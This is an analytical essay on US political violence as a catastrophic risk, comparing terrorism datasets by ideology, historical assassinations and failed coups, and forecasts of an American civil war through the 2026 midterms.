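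The University of Maryland's database is much broader. It recorded 154 terrorist plots and attacks in the first half of 2025, 85% more than a year earlier, according to Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025). *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026) counts 2,976 crimes for 2023–2025, but that total includes hate crimes and attacks at schools and workplaces.

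The trend is less clear over a longer period. An updated Cato Institute study found no statistically significant rise in the number of deadly attacks since 1975. Its best estimate was a rise of about 7% every three years, which would almost triple the number over the whole period, but deadly attacks are so rare that the data can't distinguish a rise of that size from no rise.

### Who does the killing

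The ranking of jihadist, right-wing and left-wing violence depends on which years and attacks one counts:

| Deaths counted | Jihadist | Right-wing | Left-wing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cato Institute, 1975–2025, all attacks | 3,118 | 363 | 68 |
| The same, without 11 September 2001 | 139 | 363 | 68 |
| The same, also without Oklahoma City | 139 | 195 | 68 |
| CSIS, 2016 to mid-2025 | 82 | 112 | 13 |

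Cato prefers the third row because the two largest attacks outweigh all the others. That row is reasonable for describing a typical attack but wrong for assessing catastrophic risk, where the largest attacks matter most.

The Conservative Action Project (2025), an alliance of conservative leaders, asked Cato to retract its first study. It objected that a count starting in 1975 misses the left-wing violence of the late 1960s and early 1970s, including 25 Weather Underground bombings of targets such as the Senate and the Pentagon. This is a good objection to any claim about the number of attacks, because left-wing groups set off many bombs in those years.

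The start date matters much less for deaths. Cato replied that the Weather Underground's bombs killed only three people, all its own members, and that the more lethal Black Liberation Army killed at most 16, some of them after 1974. Adding all 16 would raise the left-wing total only from 68 to 84. An earlier start would also add right-wing murders, such as those in the 1963 bombing of a black church in Birmingham, Alabama, and a much earlier one would add thousands of lynchings.

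Another complaint in the letter was that Cato left out the deaths of 11 September, but Cato's tables give totals both with and without them. The letter's complaints about motive are harder to settle. Robert Long murdered eight people at spas near Atlanta in 2021, apparently to remove sexual temptation. Cato counts him as a right-wing terrorist because he had religious motives and wanted to intimidate others, but it lists the case among its controversial ones. Four researchers independently classified the killers in Cato's data and agreed 95.7% of the time. This shows that people can apply Cato's rules consistently, though the rules could still be wrong.

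Other organisations use different counting rules. According to RSIS's *Western Far-Right Terrorism in 2025 and Beyond*, the ADL attributed every extremist killing of 2024 to the right. Yet CSIS counts the murder of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson that December as left-wing terrorism, so the ADL must have left it out. Unlike Cato, the ADL also includes murders that extremists commit for personal reasons.

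Counting incidents instead of deaths can reverse the ranking of left-wing and right-wing violence. CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) found five left-wing attacks and plots in the first half of 2025 and only one from the right, the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents outnumbered right-wing ones. Critics writing in Just Security replied that five cases were far too few to show a trend. They also named several right-wing cases that CSIS had left out, including that of a teenage neo-Nazi accused of killing his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Trump.

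A later CSIS count for all of 2025 showed a narrower gap, with ten attacks and plots against the government attributed to the left and eight to the right, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Antigovernment Violence Hits a 30-Year High* (2026). *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism* (2025), by Byman and McCabe, the researchers behind the CSIS figures, largely accepts the point about small numbers and says that a few borderline cases can change an apparent trend. It also explains that CSIS generally leaves out riots and most property damage, including attacks on Tesla cars. Conservatives complain that this makes the left look less violent than it is.

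Left-wing attacks have probably become more common, from a very low level. Right-wing attackers have still killed far more people than left-wing attackers in every count here that covers a long period.

### The 2026 midterms

The evidence for 2026 consists mostly of threats and surveys. A New York Times investigation found thousands of violent threats against elected officials between 2024 and August 2026, and officeholders said the problem was getting worse (Political Wire, *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats*, 2026). McCabe warned in *The Terrorism Threat to the 2026 Midterm Elections* (September 2026) that attacks were possible because terrorists had targeted each of the past several election cycles.

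The weeks of early voting passed without a major incident. *Good News on Political Violence* (Kleinfeld 2026) reports that threats and harassment against local officials rose around the time of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, then fell to their lowest level since Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative began collecting data. In a panel survey by Garen Wintemute's team, 51 of 53 measures of support for political violence had also fallen.

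The Bridging Divides Initiative asked Kleinfeld to use its figures with caution, because surveys of local officials still suggest high levels of harassment. The Times figures cover more than two years, so they don't rule out a recent fall. I put more weight on Wintemute's survey than on either count of threats, because the same people answer it each time and it doesn't depend on officials reporting the threats they receive.

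### The world trend

Terrorism killed 7,555 people worldwide in 2024, 13% fewer than the year before, according to the Global Terrorism Index published in March 2025 by the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank in Sydney. But the number of countries with at least one attack rose from 58 to 66. More than half of the deaths were in the Sahel, the belt of Africa south of the Sahara.

Wars between and within states killed well over 100,000 people in the same year. Most deaths from terrorism occur in places already at war, so a worldwide correlation between terrorism and war is weak evidence of which causes the other.

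### Assassination and war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife in Sarajevo. An accomplice's bomb had missed the archduke that morning, and Princip got a clear shot only because the archduke's driver took a wrong turn and stopped close to him. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. The assassination therefore led to a global catastrophe, the First World War, which killed more than 15 million people.

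Princip's assassination of Franz Ferdinand in 1914 led to a world war only because many other conditions were in place. Serbian officers had given Princip's group weapons, which gave Austria-Hungary a state to blame. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff had already urged war against Serbia about 25 times in 1913. Franz Ferdinand had argued against such a war, so his death also removed an opponent of it. Germany promised Austria-Hungary support, and Russia mobilised to protect Serbia. Germany's war plan called for a quick attack on France through Belgium, which brought in Britain.

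In 1898, an Italian anarchist stabbed the Austrian empress Elisabeth to death in Geneva. Italy was Austria-Hungary's ally, nobody thought its government was responsible, and no war followed. Anarchists also killed a French president, a Spanish prime minister, an Italian king and an American president between 1894 and 1901. None of these killings led to war either.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied what assassinations usually do by comparing successful attempts on national leaders with failed ones. Comparing countries with and without assassinations would have been misleading, because people try to kill leaders mostly in troubled times. They collected 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004 and used the 251 in which the attacker fired a weapon or set off a bomb. The leader died in 59 of these.

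Once a gun has been fired or a bomb has exploded, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of luck. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. If success is close to random, failed attempts show roughly what would have happened if the assassinated leaders had survived.

Jones and Olken found that assassinations had the clearest effect in dictatorships. After an autocrat was killed, a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. Successful assassinations also tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, but there was no sign that they generally started wars in countries at peace.

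Rwanda fits this pattern. A peace agreement had recently halted its civil war when someone shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane in April 1994. Hutu extremists, who had already been training militias and distributing weapons, then organised a genocide that killed at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days.

The study provides less evidence about the rare assassination that starts a great war. Its data exclude the assassination at Sarajevo because Franz Ferdinand was an heir, not a national leader. Even if none of the 59 leaders' deaths in the data had started a great war, the true rate could still be as high as 5% by the usual statistical standard. A rate of one world war per hundred assassinations would barely change the average effect, but it would account for nearly all the expected deaths.

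The United States would not blame a foreign rival for an attack by an ordinary American gunman. An attack linked to a foreign government would be much more like the 1914 assassination in Sarajevo. In November 2024 American prosecutors charged a man and alleged that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had told him to plan Trump's murder. Had such a plot succeeded, the president's successor would have been under enormous pressure to retaliate.

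### Failed putsches and later power

Hitler tried to seize power on 8 November 1923 in the same Munich beer hall that he left ahead of schedule in 1939. He and several hundred armed men took over a meeting of Bavaria's leaders and announced a national revolution. The next day about 2,000 of his supporters marched into the city centre, where police opened fire. Four police officers and about 15 marchers died, and the putsch collapsed.

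Hitler used his treason trial to publicize his views. The judges gave him the minimum sentence of five years, and he was released after about nine months. He then decided to pursue power through elections while keeping the party's street fighters.

In the election of May 1928 the Nazis won only 2.6% of the vote. They reached 18% in 1930, after the Depression had begun, and 37% in July 1932. In January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, on the advice of conservatives who expected to control him. The failed putsch had made Hitler famous, and his lenient sentence had allowed him to return to politics. But without the Depression and the help of those conservatives, he would probably have remained a minor figure in German history.

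Munich is famous because of what Hitler did later, which makes it a poor basis for estimating how often failed plotters return. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 230 failed. Their data record whether each attempt succeeded, but not what became of those who failed. Some well-known cases from before and during that period show how much the results vary:

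| Failed attempt | How the authorities responded | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuba, 1953 | Amnesty after less than two years | Fidel Castro took power in 1959 |
| Venezuela, 1992 | Release after two years | Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 |
| Finland, 1932 | Ban on the far-right Lapua Movement, mercy for most rebels | Its successor party never won more than 14 of 200 seats |
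| Spain, 1981 | 30-year sentences for the main leaders | The army accepted a Socialist government in 1982 |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Amnesty in 1994 | The plotters never regained control of the country |

Lenient punishment after their failed revolts helped Hitler, Castro and Chávez later take power, but Finland and Russia also punished most of their rebels lightly, and those rebels did not later take power. Hitler, Castro and Chávez had each won a public following and faced a government that had lost much of its support. The Soviet plotters had no such following, and the state they wanted to save broke up within four months of their coup attempt.

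Whether the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol counts as an attempted coup depends on the definition. Powell and Thyne count attempts to remove a sitting executive, but the attackers supported Trump, who was still president. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which keeps another database of coups, uses a broader definition and classified the attack as an attempted coup.

### Forecasts of an American civil war

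The political scientist Barbara Walter gave the best-known warning of civil war in *How Civil Wars Start* (2022). She drew on research by a CIA-funded task force, which found two strong predictors of civil war. One is a government somewhere between democracy and autocracy. The other is political parties organised around race, religion or ethnicity rather than policy. Countries with both had just under a 4% risk of civil war each year.

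By one widely used scale, the United States briefly dropped out of the range for full democracies after the 2020 election. A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to

1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 0.34,

or about one chance in three over a decade.

James Fearon and David Laitin arrived at a far lower figure in their study of 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. In their model, a country at the median income had about an 11% chance of a new civil war in ten years, while one richer than 90% of countries had a chance of about 1%. They argued that grievances are common almost everywhere, and that rebels succeed where the state is too poor and weak to police its territory. The United States is much richer than the countries in that top group were.

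The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, mainly because they compare the United States with different countries. Most countries with both of Walter's warning signs have been poor, with weak armies and little experience of democracy. The rich countries in Fearon and Laitin's data mostly had less hostile politics than the United States has now. I think the lower estimate is the better starting point, because wealth and a strong state directly affect whether rebels can keep fighting. It should be raised to account for polarisation, though nobody knows by how much.

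Sceptics also point out that the army has stayed loyal. On 3 January 2021 all ten living former defence secretaries published a letter saying that the armed forces had no role in deciding an election, and no unit sided with the rioters on 6 January. In 1861, by contrast, state governments organised the rebellion and hundreds of army officers resigned to join it. A divided army or a state government in armed defiance of Washington would be a far more worrying sign than another attack by a lone gunman. But the army's loyalty is weaker protection against tyranny than against civil war, because an army can be loyal to a president who is breaking the law.

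In *The Return of Political Violence*, Kalmoe (2026) takes a position between the two camps, as he thinks current violence is far below that of America's worst eras but that current trends look like the beginnings of those eras. But the start of a wave of violence that fades looks much the same. The bombings of the early 1970s, for example, did not lead to a civil war.

Fear of the other party could make war or state breakdown more likely. Very few Americans support partisan violence, but Democrats think that 45.5% of Republicans support partisan murder, and Republicans think that 42% of Democrats do, according to research cited by CSIS. People who overestimate this support may arm themselves or excuse a first strike by their own side. Correcting these overestimates is probably one of the cheaper ways to lower the risk.

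Even a civil war might not kill enough people directly to be a global catastrophe. The conflict in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people out of a population of 1.5 million. The same share of today's American population would be about 800,000. The American Civil War killed about 700,000 out of 31 million, which would now be nearly 8 million, still short of the ten million threshold. A modern war could be deadlier, but the most serious danger to the rest of the world would come from nuclear weapons and from the loss of a country on which many others depend for trade and defence.

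### Since the Capitol attack

Several recent attacks could have started the first route. A gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024. In June 2025 another killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, and three months later a third killed Kirk. Kleinfeld feared that Kirk's death would spread violence from disturbed individuals to the general population, but no wave of revenge followed.

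She considers several explanations, including that Trump's supporters were satisfied with the government's response, and settles on one: society "blinked" when people saw how bad things could get. This describes the outcome more than it explains it. Whatever the reason, the killings did not set off an escalating cycle of violence, even in a very hostile political climate.

The second route has more support. Trump won an election four years after a violent attempt to keep him in office failed, and he granted clemency to the people convicted over that attempt. Brazil's Supreme Court, by contrast, sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro in September 2025 to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. His supporters had stormed government buildings in January 2023.

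But the comparison with Munich soon fails. Trump had already been president and led one of the two main parties, so the attack did not make him famous, and it probably lost him votes. Hitler banned every other party within six months of becoming chancellor, whereas Trump's opponents won the midterms almost two years after his return, in what Kleinfeld calls a "blow out".

The government's response to political violence remains worth watching. After Kirk's murder, Trump declared antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a domestic terrorist organisation, although US law has no such designation. He also told counterterrorism officials to concentrate on domestic groups, with what the Cato Institute calls a thinly veiled focus on the left. Cato argues that the number of killings comes nowhere near justifying this.

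Events since 2021 support the civil war route least. In *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*, Byman, Margolis and colleagues (2026) find that the terrorist threat inside the United States comes mainly from lone actors and loose networks. No rebel group holds US territory, and the army has not split.

Political violence has done its most visible damage through intimidation, without a war or a coup. In 2025, a fifth of the attacks and plots with a specific target were aimed at public officials or other public figures, according to ISD. Kleinfeld writes that threats have driven officials from their jobs and made judges afraid to issue difficult rulings, and that some politicians admit threats have changed their votes.
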